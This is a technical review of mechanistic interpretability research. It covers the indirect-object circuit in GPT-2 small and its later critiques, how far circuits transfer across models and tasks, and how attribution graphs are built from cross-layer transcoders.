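Makelov and colleagues found a real case in the neurons of GPT-2 small's MLP layer 8, which lies between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers. They searched there for a direction that would change the answer as if they had altered the position signal, and they found one, although patching the layer's entire output had little effect. The direction also depended on a component that has no effect on the layer's output, like $h_1$ in the example. When they searched the residual stream where the known circuit should carry the position signal, they found a direction that passed these checks.

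Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) disputed this interpretation in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. Several of them had developed the search method that Makelov and colleagues used. They argued that the definition of an illusion is too broad because it also covers intuitive explanations that most researchers would want to keep. They also attributed the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions.

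The two groups disagree about which cases the name should apply to, but that doesn't affect the arithmetic in the table. Patching a component along one direction can change the model's answer even if that component normally contributes nothing to it, so a changed answer doesn't establish where the information is. Patching the whole component as well is an easy check.

The original circuit is less vulnerable to this problem, because Wang and colleagues replaced a head's entire output with one that the head actually produces on some sentence. The later work also supports the position signal, since the direction that passed the checks was at the location expected from the circuit.

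### Repeating both names

If GPT-2 small dropped every repeated name, it should fail when both names are repeated. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) tested prompts that mention the indirect object two or three times. One prompt adds "Mary was happy" before John gives away the drink. They report that the model still gives the right answer with about 89% "confidence". This is presumably the share of prompts on which it prefers the right name, because Wang and colleagues found that the mean probability of that name was only 36% in a similar test.

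The wording of the extra text seems to matter. The share was about 77% in the earlier test by Wang and colleagues. *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) reports 68.4% accuracy with the added text "Mary was talking on the phone".

Nainani and colleagues then ran the 26-head circuit by itself and found that it did better than the full model on these prompts. The improvement comes from how the circuit is isolated. The original circuit includes duplicate-token and induction heads only at S2, where the subject's name is repeated. At the second "Mary", the experiment replaces these heads' outputs with averages, which removes their signal that her name is repeated too. The S-inhibition heads then attend mostly to S2 and steer the name movers away from John, as in an ordinary sentence. Nainani and colleagues call this "S2 hacking".

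The isolated circuit's success is therefore a by-product of the knockout and doesn't explain how the intact model handles the new prompts. Tracing the circuit again on those prompts showed that the model reuses all the original heads and adds connections that bring in information from the extra names. This is good evidence that the model uses these heads beyond the templates they were found on.

### Circuits found on one kind of sentence

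Rai and colleagues also questioned whether a task has a single circuit. They ran an automatic search separately on several forms of the indirect-object task. Each resulting circuit contained 5% of the model's connections, or about 1,600 in GPT-2 small. They then scored each circuit on the other forms, where a score of 1 means the circuit recovers the model's full logit difference.

They compared pairs of forms that differ in only one respect, such as the order of the names or the number of people. A transfer failed if the circuit found on one form scored lower on the other form than that form's own circuit did, by more than random variation in the test sentences could explain. Of the seven pairs they tested in GPT-2 small, six transferred in only one direction and one transferred in neither.

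This looks like strong evidence that different sentences use different mechanisms, but some of the failures may come from the search. The scores that Rai and colleagues report for the circuit found on subject-first sentences ("When John and Mary went ...") show why:

| Test sentences | Circuit found on the same form | Circuit found on subject-first sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Subject first | 0.85 | 0.85 |
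| Indirect object first | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| Passive ("John was given ...") | 0.52 | 0.85 |
| Both names repeated | 0.56 | 0.89 |
| Three people | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| Letters instead of names | 0.83 | 0.77 |

On three of the five other forms (passive sentences, repeated names and three people), the subject-first circuit recovers more of the model's behaviour than the circuit found on that form, and on the other two it comes within 0.06 of that circuit. The search therefore missed useful connections on those three forms, so a circuit's failure to transfer to another form needn't mean that the model uses a different mechanism there.

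A second search method helps to separate the two explanations because it ablates each connection directly instead of estimating the effect from gradients. The circuits it found for ordinary sentences and for sentences that repeat both names each worked well on the other type of sentence, with scores of 0.94 and 0.95. This fits the finding by Nainani and colleagues that the model reuses the same heads.

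Two differences persisted under both methods. Circuits found on sentences that mention the indirect object first did poorly on subject-first sentences, scoring 0.52 and 0.54, while circuits found on subject-first sentences scored 0.85 and 0.94. Circuits for names also failed to transfer to letters, and circuits for letters failed to transfer to names. The letter prompts mention "Person X" and "Person Y" and end in "Person", so both possible answers have already followed that word earlier in the prompt. Ordinary induction could therefore play a larger part in the letter prompts, which could help explain why their circuit differs.

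The difference between name orders matters more for the original work, because Wang and colleagues pooled both orders when they measured faithfulness. A good average score on pooled data can come from a circuit that combines two mechanisms. Rai and colleagues showed this by searching for one circuit on an equal mixture of indirect-object sentences and repeated sequences. The circuit they found scored 0.63 on both tasks, although the circuit found on repeated sequences alone scored −0.47 on the indirect-object task.

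### An accuracy of 80% or 99.3%

Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, report that GPT-2 small gets 79.7% of 300 indirect-object prompts right, far below the original 99.3%. Most of the gap probably comes from the scoring. Wang and colleagues counted an answer as right if the indirect object's logit was higher than the subject's. Moghadasi and Ghaderi generated the model's most likely continuation and required the first word to be the right name. Their rule counts a continuation starting with "the" or "his" as a failure, even if the indirect object's logit is much higher than the subject's.

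The newer paper describes its result as in line with the original paper, which does not report that figure for its standard sentences. The prompts also differ. One of the eight objects in the newer set is "the keys", which doesn't fit the original templates because they put "a" before the object's first mention.

The object "the keys" caused most of the failures. The model failed on 42 of the 45 prompts that used it and on only 19 of the other 255. When Moghadasi and Ghaderi generated new prompts with different random seeds, the failure rates for "the keys" were still between 75% and 93%. They don't report what the model wrote instead. It may have continued "gave the keys to" with "the", as in "the keys to the car", in which case these failures are not evidence about how the model chooses between names.

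The audit used a sparse autoencoder to look for features that are more active when the model fails. The strongest, a layer 8 feature automatically labelled "cryptographic keys", had an average activation about 56 times higher on failures. This suggested that the wrong sense of "keys" was disrupting the task. But when Moghadasi and Ghaderi removed the feature, the number of right answers on the 45 prompts fell from three to two. In four of the five sets of prompts, a different feature was strongest. They concluded that the feature was a correlate of failure, and that removing it had ruled out only the simplest causal explanation.

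### Which of the original claims still hold

Later work best supports the central part of the original account, in which name movers copy a name to the output and S-inhibition heads influence which name they copy. The model reuses these heads when both names are repeated, and they are also involved in many of its mistakes. Later work also supports the finding that the negative name movers reduce the model's preference for the right answer, and it identifies copy suppression as a function they serve outside this task.

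Other claims needed revision. Self-repair does not require dropout, and some of the apparent backup comes from rescaling and reduced suppression. The position signal seems to record whether the repeated name first appeared before or after "and", rather than the distance between its two mentions that Wang and colleagues had expected.

The three-step algorithm is limited to sentences like the original templates, in which only one name is repeated. The 87% faithfulness score also applies only to those templates and to one method of ablating the rest of the model. The 99.3% accuracy measures only the choice between two names, so it is little indication of how often GPT-2 small would write the correct one.

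## Whether the celebrated circuits are typical of neural networks

Researchers found curve detectors in one image classifier, induction heads in some very small transformers, and the indirect-object identification circuit in GPT-2 small. These circuits could be typical in several senses. The same circuits might appear in other models, their parts might do other jobs in the same model, or most of what networks do might break down into circuits this small and easy to read. A circuit could recur in every model and share its parts with other tasks even if most of what networks do doesn't break down this way.

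### The same circuit in other models

Curve features and induction heads have turned up in many networks, but the indirect-object circuit is a less certain case. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, looked for it in the Pythia models, using the 154 training snapshots of each model. They studied circuits for four simple tasks in models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. For each circuit, they used an automatic method to search for the smallest set of connections that kept at least 80% of the model's performance.

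Every model except the smallest learned the indirect-object task. Name mover heads appeared after 2 to 8 billion tokens of training, at about the time each model began to succeed. Which heads acted as name movers then changed as training continued. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head became a name mover after 4 billion tokens and stopped being one at 30 billion, but other heads took over and performance held steady. Tigges and colleagues suggested that self-repair might help keep performance steady, but they did not test it.

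To find out whether the procedure also stayed the same, they measured each step separately. For example, they ablated the signal from the S-inhibition heads to the name movers, and divided the effect by the effect of ablating the signals from all earlier heads to the name movers. Once the circuit had formed, these ratios were stable in every model with at least 160 million parameters. The ratios were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that write the answer.

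This is good evidence that the main steps recur, although a ratio of 50% means that heads outside the description account for half of the effect. Tigges and colleagues chose the heads anew at each snapshot by testing for the known roles. A stable ratio therefore shows that some heads always fill those roles, but other things could have changed. Larger models also tended to use more components for the same task, with correlations between 0.6 and 0.9 depending on the task.

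In GPT-2 small, the negative name movers lower the score of the right answer, an odd feature that does not seem to be general. In the Pythia models, the corresponding heads mostly lower the score of the wrong name and so help. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, found the same pattern as in Pythia in GPT-2 Medium, where a single negative head attends to the repeated name and contributes more to the logit difference than any other head.

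All of these models are transformers of similar design. Even among such models, GPT-Neo is a likely exception, since Conmy remarks that it does the task through a combination of MLP layers. This suggests that a model can learn the same behaviour in a rather different way.

### Parts that serve several tasks

If a model used a separate circuit for every task, a full catalogue of its circuits would be no easier to understand than the model itself. To test whether models do this, Merullo and colleagues compared the indirect-object task with one called Colored Objects. After one solved example, a prompt might list a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, then ask for the colour of the pencil. GPT-2 Small does badly at this task, so they used GPT-2 Medium, after first reproducing the indirect-object circuit there.

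Of the 32 heads in at least one of the two circuits, 25 (78%) are in both. Two random sets of similar size from the model's 384 heads would share about two. In both tasks, duplicate-token and induction heads detect the word that appears twice, and mostly the same mover heads copy the answer. The circuits differ in the middle step, where S-inhibition heads steer the movers away from the repeated name in the names task, and three "content gatherer" heads steer them towards the right colour in the colours task.

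GPT-2 Medium always names one of the three colours in the question but picks the right one only 49.6% of the time. Its S-inhibition heads are active, but they spread their attention over all the colours and give the mover heads no useful signal. Merullo and colleagues forced three of these S-inhibition heads and the negative mover head to attend to the two wrong colours, which raised accuracy to 93.7% without introducing new mistakes.

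The experimenters had to know the right answer to do this, so the higher accuracy does not mean they found a way to improve the model. Forcing only the negative head gave 78.1%, which is not very surprising, since that head directly lowers the score of whatever it attends to. Forcing only the S-inhibition heads gave 81.5%, which is more interesting. The mover heads also attended less to the wrong colours after the intervention, as expected from the analysis of names in GPT-2 small.

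Merullo and colleagues chose the colour task because it seemed to need a similar strategy, so we should not expect 78% overlap in general. They also traced two less similar tasks:

| Task | Components in its circuit | Shared with the indirect-object circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Greater-than (a war's end year) | 18 | 3 (17%) |
| Naming a country's capital | 16 | 4 (25%) |

The shared parts were induction heads in the first task and mover heads in the second. Larger models may also reuse individual heads less often. The ten most important heads for names and the ten for colours had five heads in common in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL. Several of the heads in GPT-2 XL still acted as movers on both tasks, so large models may reuse a type of head without reusing the same heads. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) sensibly concludes that researchers should not assume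 either that reuse will occur in a new setting or that it will fail.

### What the choice of cases hides

Researchers chose the standard cases partly because they were easy to study, and each property that made them easy to study also leaves something out.

Detecting curves and identifying indirect objects both follow rules that can be stated in a sentence. A researcher can say in advance what the network should do, then build a second input that differs only in the relevant respect. Much of what language models do, such as continuing an argument or keeping to a tone, has no such rule and no obvious second input to patch from.

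When an answer is one token long, researchers can reduce the behaviour to a single number, the logit difference, but no such number can describe an answer several sentences long.

Researchers also prefer tasks the model nearly always gets right. Rai and colleagues write that studying circuits is only meaningful for behaviour a model reliably shows, and they tested each model only on tasks it did reasonably well. Choosing tasks this way makes sense for explaining a skill, but it hides failures, such as the indirect-object errors that the 26-head circuit mostly does not reproduce. The colour task is a useful exception because the model fails half the time, and much of the failure comes from heads that are present but receive a poor signal.

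Finally, the standard examples come disproportionately from the parts of networks that are easiest to interpret. Curve detectors are close to the pixels. In the indirect-object task, the answer is already in the prompt, so attention heads can perform much of the observable computation by moving it. MLP layers matter more when the model has to supply information that isn't in the prompt. In the capitals task, Merullo and colleagues found that MLP layers build up information at the country's position before any mover head reads it. In the greater-than task, MLP layers do most of the comparison between numbers.

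### Multiple-choice answers in a 70-billion-parameter model

In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) used the same methods to study how Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model about 600 times the size of GPT-2 small, answers multiple-choice exam questions with a letter from A to D. The 7-billion-parameter version scores 26% when it has to give the letter, which is about chance, but 32% when scored on the text of the answers. The large model scores 68% with letters, so it has an ability the smaller one lacks.

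"Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale? Evidence from Multiple Choice Capabilities in Chinchilla" keeps the problem manageable by using multiple-choice questions from six subjects in which Chinchilla does particularly well. It also examines only how the model picks the letter for the correct answer, not how it determines which answer is correct.

Of the model's 5,120 attention heads and 80 MLP layers, 32 heads and 13 MLP layers accounted for 80% of the positive direct effect on the right letter. When Lieberum and colleagues patched these 45 components from one question into another, they recovered most of the model's performance. The 45 are only the components that write directly to the output, so the full circuit may not be sparser than the one with 26 heads out of 144. The patching was denoising, which can restore an answer through the last stage of a circuit without identifying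 everything that feeds it.

It was harder to find out what the components represent. The most interesting ones, called "correct letter" heads, attend from the end of the prompt to the right letter and copy it. Lieberum and colleagues compressed the information that guides this attention to three dimensions without losing performance, and guessed that it represents a position in a list, such as "second item".

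If the guess were right, the compressed heads would work with any labels. They recovered only a third to a half of the loss when random capital letters replaced A to D, although changing the punctuation made no real difference. The heads therefore seem to combine general information about list position with something specific to the usual letters. Lieberum and colleagues called their explanation partial and suggested that simple algorithmic tasks can be quite interpretable even when the features that implement them are messy. The position signal in the indirect-object circuit posed a milder version of this problem.

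### Few-shot learning with 79 or 189 heads

Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, studied a behaviour that matters more in practice. They gave three language models with 3 to 4 billion parameters (Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B) up to twelve labelled sentences and a new one to label. The labels were arbitrary, such as "bar" for complaints and "foo" for pleasant remarks, so the models had to learn their meaning from the prompt.

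In their account, the model uses the labels in the prompt as a kind of memory:

1. About 20 heads in the middle layers write the class of each sentence, such as "complaint", at the position of its label.
2. About 90 "reader" heads in the upper layers attend from the end of the prompt to labels whose stored class matches the new sentence, and copy them.
3. A signal that some label has appeared twice turns the reading on. Without it, the readers attend mostly to the first token and copy nothing useful.
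4. About two dozen "brake" heads lower the score of the label that appeared most recently, which corrects the readers' bias towards recent examples.

Gao and Gao describe the readers as induction heads that match a class instead of a token. This fits the looser rule that Olsson and colleagues proposed, at least for this kind of task.

No single head has a large effect on the margin, which is the log-probability of the right label minus that of the wrong one. Gao and Gao find that removing any one reader head in Qwen3-4B lowers the margin by at most 0.09 nats, while removing twenty together lowers it by 0.74. No head directly adds more than 0.2 nats, so a margin of 1.3 nats needs at least seven heads.

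They argued that the model needs many readers because each one's output is weak. But when they removed 17 of the top 20 and amplified the other three, they recovered about half of the lost margin with one kind of label and very little with the other. The readers must therefore carry partly different information, and it is still unclear why training spread the work across so many of them.

To test the account as a whole, they kept only the named heads at the end of the prompt and gave every other head there its output from another prompt. The table shows the resulting margins in Qwen3-4B, worked out from the changes they report:

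| Heads kept | Margin, symbol labels such as "foo" | Margin, rare-word labels |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,152 (the full model) | 0.55 | 1.14 |
| 79 named heads | 0.27 | 0.67 |
| 189 named heads | 1.44 | 2.40 |
| 189 random heads | −0.09 | 0.16 |

Gao and Gao say that the 79 heads keep about 60% of the margin. In this test, the heads keep 49% with symbol labels and 59% with rare words. Gao and Gao added 110 heads after studying prompts with more meaningful labels, and the larger circuit's margin is more than twice the full model's.

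They regard the larger circuit as complete in the layers where the mechanism operates, because removing the remaining heads there only helps. But the smaller circuit is better by Wang and colleagues' faithfulness criterion, because its margin for symbol labels differs from the model's by 0.28, compared with 0.89 for the larger circuit. The heads outside the larger circuit normally suppress the answer, so an account of what the model does would have to include them.

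The test also covers only the half of the mechanism that reads the stored labels. At every position before the last, all the heads worked normally, including those that store the classes. Gao and Gao acknowledge this limit and rely on separate patching experiments for how the model writes the labels.

Gao and Gao say their account differs from a sparse circuit in minimality. They did not run the minimality test that Wang and colleagues used, in which a head can count as necessary once similar heads are removed. Their 189 heads are 16% of the model's 1,152, about the same share as Wang and colleagues' 26 out of 144 (18%). The bigger difference is that Wang and colleagues could describe most of their heads one at a time, whereas Gao and Gao often had to describe a whole population by the direction it reads or writes.

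Invented labels also made the task cleaner than ordinary few-shot learning. When the labels were real words that fit the sentences, such as "animal" and "food", the margin in Qwen3-4B was 5.40. When the researchers swapped the two words so that the examples contradicted their meanings, it was 0.35. Let $R$ be the part of the margin that follows the examples and $P$ the part that follows the words' meanings:

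$$R + P = 5.40, \qquad R - P = 0.35$$

This gives about 2.9 for $R$ and 2.5 for $P$, so nearly half of the model's preference comes from what the words mean. Gao and Gao found that this part lies outside their circuit.

The roles were much the same in all three models, although different heads filled them. Reader and brake populations also appeared in Qwen models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. But when Gao and Gao trained a transformer with only 3.4 million parameters on an artificial version of the task, it needed one or two reader heads. Circuits in tiny models may therefore be neat partly because the models are small.

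### How many circuits fit one task

A circuit is not identifiable if quite different sets of components pass the same tests, because the evidence then does not single it out. A paper that presents one circuit for a task can give the impression that no other would pass.

Sometimes this happens because the model really is redundant. In the small transformers that Singh and colleagues studied, the other induction heads together did as well as the strongest one. In other cases the test may be too easy. The indirect-object circuits that Zhang and colleagues compared varied widely in size, yet under mean ablation they all gave the same answer as GPT-2 small on nearly every sentence the model gets right.

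A high faithfulness score also doesn't show whether a circuit contains one mechanism or two. Rai and colleagues found this in both GPT-2 small and a larger model, Llama 3.1 8B. In Llama, their circuits for addition and for remembering which object is in which box each failed on the other's task, with faithfulness scores of −0.17 and 0.12. A single circuit found using an equal mixture of the two tasks scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. About 98% of its connections were also in at least one of the separate circuits, so it was mostly a combination of the two.

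A single task may also involve a similar mixture. Rai and colleagues compared 136 pairs of variants of the same task across three models, and each variant's circuit worked on the other variant in only 43 pairs. Induction circuits, which continue repeated sequences, transferred both ways in all nine pairs, while circuits for the indirect-object task did so in three of 21. Some circuits probably failed to transfer because the search missed useful connections, as in GPT-2 small. Even so, induction seems to be a more uniform mechanism than the one for choosing names.

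None of these experiments shows how many equally good circuits exist for a task. But they suggest treating a published circuit as one of possibly several sets of components that reproduce the behaviour under a particular test, unless researchers have ruled out the alternatives.

### Circuits as model organisms

Wang and colleagues answered the complaint that their case is narrow by comparing such cases to the model organisms of biology. Geneticists study fruit flies because the flies are cheap and breed quickly. The fly is useful even though it isn't an average animal, because much of what geneticists learn from it also holds for other species. By this standard, the important question is which findings carried over to other neural networks.

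Several mechanisms from these circuits also appear in other models. Tigges and colleagues found induction heads throughout the Pythia family, and Merullo and colleagues found them used in several tasks in GPT-2 Medium. Self-repair appeared in a 7-billion-parameter model, and Lieberum and colleagues suspected it in Chinchilla. Copy suppression recurs in GPT-2 Medium and Pythia, and the brakes that Gao and Gao describe do something similar. Lieberum and colleagues described content gatherer heads in Chinchilla, and Merullo and colleagues later recognised them in a much smaller model.

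Other findings carried over less well. Which heads are involved, how many there are, and whether the negative heads help or hurt all vary between models. The claim that induction heads account for most in-context learning has not held up for few-shot tasks in larger models, at least for heads that match literal tokens.

I think the model-organism defence works for types of component and for methods. Merullo and colleagues used an analysis of GPT-2 small to predict which heads to adjust in another model on another task, which is the kind of use a model organism is meant for. The defence gives much less support to the expectation that other behaviours will break down into a couple of dozen parts with clear roles.

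The list of successes also partly reflects where researchers looked. They have a standard score for each familiar type of head, so searching a new model can find familiar types and miss unfamiliar ones. Gao and Gao partly avoided this by removing heads one at a time and recording the effect, regardless of the head's role. In the upper layers of Qwen3-4B, most of the heads that mattered fitted roles they had already described. In the first 20 layers, 636 of the 640 heads each changed the margin by less than 0.02 nats. Together, the early heads outside the 79-head circuit contributed 0.16 to 0.29 nats, which Gao and Gao could not attribute to any particular part.

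## How attribution graphs are built

The language-model circuits in the previous sections mostly use whole attention heads as nodes, which is coarse, and leave out the MLP layers. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes a method from Anthropic that addresses both problems. For a single prompt, the method produces an attribution graph, a diagram of which features influenced which others and the output. The researchers developed it on an 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model.

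Many MLP neurons are polysemantic, which makes them poor nodes for an attribution graph. Sparse autoencoders find less polysemantic features, but these describe the activations at one point in the model, not how the model computed them. A feature before an MLP layer affects a feature after it through thousands of neurons, and which neurons fire depends on the input, so no fixed weight connects the two features.

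### Transcoders

A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to predict an MLP layer's output from the layer's input. Its features replace the layer's neurons, so researchers can calculate directly how strongly one feature contributes to a later one. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) tested this on GPT-2 small with nine blind case studies. The researchers picked a feature at random and tried to infer what it responds to from its connections, without looking at any text that activates it. In one case, the connections suggested a surname followed by a year and a semicolon inside brackets, a common format for academic citations.

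Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. Let $x^{\ell}$ be the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and $y^{\ell}$ the output of that layer's MLP. The feature activations $a^{\ell}$ and the predicted output $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ are

$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

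JumpReLU leaves a value unchanged if it is above a threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. Training minimises

$$\sum_{\ell} \lVert \hat{y}^{\ell} - y^{\ell} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{\ell}\sum_i \tanh\!\big(c\,\lVert W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell}\rVert\, a_i^{\ell}\big)$$

As with a sparse autoencoder, the two terms penalise poor predictions and active features. Because tanh levels off at 1, the penalty on a feature barely grows once the feature is strongly active, so the total penalty on features roughly counts the active ones. The constants $\lambda$ and $c$ set how heavy this penalty is and how soon it levels off.

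The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model has 10 million features, of which about 88 are active on a typical token. The largest one for Haiku has 30 million, with about 235 active. Their normalised prediction errors are about 11.5% and 21.7%, respectively.

Cross-layer transcoders make the graphs shorter because their features can write to many layers. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders, one per layer, gave a path of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer version collapsed them into features in the first layer. This is easier to read, but it could hide something the model does. For example, the per-layer graph showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing one another, which the cross-layer graph did not show.

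### The replacement model

Replacing every MLP output with the transcoder's prediction gives a replacement model, in which attention works as usual. This is a hard test of the transcoder because small errors in early layers can grow in later ones. For the 18-layer model, the best replacement model had the same top prediction as the original on 50% of test prompts.

Ameisen and colleagues used only prompts that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence. This makes the test harder by excluding easy predictions, but it also excludes the original model's mistakes. The 50% figure therefore doesn't measure whether the replacement model makes the same mistakes as the original, a test on which the indirect-object circuit did badly.

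A model that agrees half the time is a poor basis for explaining a particular answer. For each prompt, the researchers therefore build a local replacement model, with two changes:

1. They add an error term to each predicted MLP output, equal to the difference between the real output and the prediction.
2. They freeze the attention patterns, and the factors that rescale the residual stream, at their values on that prompt.

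The local model's output now matches the original's exactly. The construction guarantees this match, so it isn't evidence that the two models compute the answer in the same way.

### Calculating the edges

The graph has four kinds of node: the prompt's tokens, active features, error terms and possible outputs. With attention and rescaling frozen, everything between two features is linear. The edge from a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ is the source's activation times a weight:

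$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}, \qquad w_{s \to t} = \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \big(W_{\text{dec},s}^{\ell_s \to \ell}\big)^{\top} J_{\ell}\; W_{\text{enc},t}$$

The source writes the vector $W_{\text{dec},s}^{\ell_s \to \ell}$ at layer $\ell$, and the target reads the direction $W_{\text{enc},t}$. The matrix $J_{\ell}$ carries the written vector to the target's layer and position through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. A feature's incoming edges sum to its value before the threshold.

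For example, the 18-layer model completes "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball". Its graph has one path from Jordan's name through basketball features, and another from the words "plays" and "sport" through features that promote sports in general. The table reduces this to four features, with invented numbers:

| Source | Target | Activation × weight | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|
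| Michael Jordan | Basketball | 4 × 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Error | Basketball | | 0.5 |
| Sport | Say a sport | 3 × 0.6 | 1.8 |
| Error | Say a sport | | 0.2 |
| Michael Jordan | Output "basketball" | 4 × 0.25 | 1.0 |
| Basketball | Output "basketball" | 2.5 × 0.8 | 2.0 |
| Say a sport | Output "basketball" | 2 × 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Error | Output "basketball" | | 1.0 |

The basketball feature receives 2.0 + 0.5 = 2.5, which is its activation in the sixth row. The output's logit is 5.0, the sum of the last four edges.

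The edges show how much each feature contributed to the activity that occurred, but they don't always predict what happens if a feature is removed. According to the edges, the Michael Jordan feature accounts for 2.6 of the logit: 1.0 directly and 2.0 × 0.8 = 1.6 through the basketball feature. But if the basketball feature's threshold is 1, removing the Michael Jordan feature leaves it with an input of 0.5, which is too little to activate it, so the logit falls by 3.0 instead of 2.6.

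### Pruning and grouping

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To find the important ones, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and divide by the target's total input, so that each node's inputs sum to 1. If $A$ is the matrix of these shares, the influence of every node on every other, over paths of any length, is

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

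In the example, the Michael Jordan feature directly supplies 20% of the input to the output node. It also supplies 80% of the input to the basketball feature, which supplies 40% of the input to the output node. The Michael Jordan feature's total influence is therefore 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.52. The sport feature's influence is 0.18, and the error terms account for the remaining 0.30.

The same calculation gives the replacement score, the share of influence on the output that traces back to the prompt's tokens rather than to error terms. The score would be 0.70 here if the tokens fully explained the first two features. On a real prompt, "Examiner interviews are available via", it was 0.61 with a cross-layer transcoder and 0.37 with per-layer transcoders.

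Pruning keeps the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence, then the edges responsible for about 98% of what remains. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500, which can still be tens of thousands of edges. The researchers chose both thresholds by hand.

Researchers then group similar features by hand into supernodes. For example, the 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", and three of its active features respond to "digital" in different contexts. Only the word's first letter matters here, so the three become one supernode. Ameisen and colleagues tried clustering features automatically, but no method produced all the groups they needed.

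Grouping features is partly subjective, but it is hard to avoid because features are often narrower than the concept a researcher has in mind. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature active on all of them, so what they would call a "say 'during'" feature is a family of narrower features.

### Testing a graph in the original model

The graph describes the local replacement model, so the researchers test it by changing features in the original model. They usually set a supernode's activations to the negative of their normal values. They recalculate the affected MLP outputs over a range of layers, hold those outputs fixed, and run the later layers. They keep attention patterns frozen throughout.

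Suppressing either the "Michael Jordan" or the "sport" supernode greatly lowered the score for "basketball" but affected the other supernode less. This fits the two separate paths in the graph.

Ameisen and colleagues point out that part of such a result is almost guaranteed. If the graph contains a chain from A to B to C, suppressing A will weaken B because the experiment uses nearly the same linear weights as the graph. The real test is whether C and the output also change. Their methods also make a graph easier to confirm. They chose the range of layers that gave the largest effect on the output, and sometimes had to push features well beyond zero. In the "DAG" case, one supernode had only a minor effect until they multiplied its activation by −5.

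Broader tests gave mixed results. Over 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph correlated with the effect that ablating the first had on the second (rank correlation 0.72). When the researchers perturbed both the local replacement model and the original, the two changed in similar directions one layer later (cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the differences grew considerably over further layers. The graphs may therefore be accurate about short steps but less so about long chains.

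### What the graphs leave out

Freezing attention removes any explanation of why a head attended where it did. Ameisen and colleagues demonstrate this with "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Haiku completes with "Sally". The graph shows "Sally" features feeding the output "Sally", but it doesn't show that the heads attended to "Sally" because it had followed "Aunt" earlier. Earlier work on induction heads did explain that step, so the researchers call its absence a kind of regression.

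Error terms have no inputs, so a path traced back to one stops there. When the researchers gave Haiku a harmful request with scrambled letters, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so they couldn't trace why the model refused.

Graphs also include only active features, so they leave out any feature that would have prevented the model's answer but was suppressed. Researchers can look for suppressed features by comparing two prompts, such as one about a famous person and one about an invented person, but they need to suspect suppression first.

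Finally, a graph covers only one prompt, so it can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but not directly how it adds any two numbers. In a joint review of the method from August 2025, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from five organisations call the graphs "execution traces" and warn that transcoders can "shatter" geometric structures. For example, other researchers have found that language models represent numbers on a helix, but the graphs for addition contain separate features for particular combinations of digits. Autoencoders seem to split up the circle of curve orientations in InceptionV1 in much the same way.

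Ameisen and colleagues tried to get a more general picture from the weights between features, which don't depend on the prompt. But a large weight can connect two features that are never active together, so it has no effect. This is called interference. To reduce it, they multiplied each weight by a measure of how often and how strongly the two features are active together. This removed many connections that made no sense, but it also hides inhibition, because two features are never active together if one always suppresses the other.

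### Tracing attention

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, add an explanation of attention. Suppose the residual stream is a sum of feature directions $v_i$ with strengths $q_i$ at the position that is searching, and $k_i$ at the position it might attend to. A head's attention score is then

$$\sum_{i,j} q_i\, k_j\; v_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, v_j \;+\; \text{terms for biases and errors}$$

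Each term measures how much one pair of features raises or lowers the score. Elhage and colleagues had expanded the score of an induction head in the same way, using token vectors instead of features.

Explaining an edge also requires knowing which heads carried it, but the number of possible routes grows exponentially with the distance between layers. In a model with 12 heads per layer, information can cross each layer through one of the heads or none, so there are 13³ = 2,197 routes across three layers. Kamath and colleagues avoid this by training sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer, so that each edge crosses only one layer. But this makes edges through MLP layers nonlinear, which transcoders were used to avoid.

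In the Aunt Sally example, some heads had moved "Aunt" information to the first "Sally", mainly because features for first names matched features for titles that precede a name. At the second "Aunt", other heads matched names in general and names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers kept these heads from matching the "name of aunt or uncle" features, Haiku stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common aunt names.

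This mechanism has the same two steps as standard induction, but the matching depends on each token's word type as well as its identity. The experiment involved roughly 3% to 10% of the model's heads. Freezing attention in all the other heads reduced the number needed by more than half, which suggests that self-repair had been hiding part of the effect.

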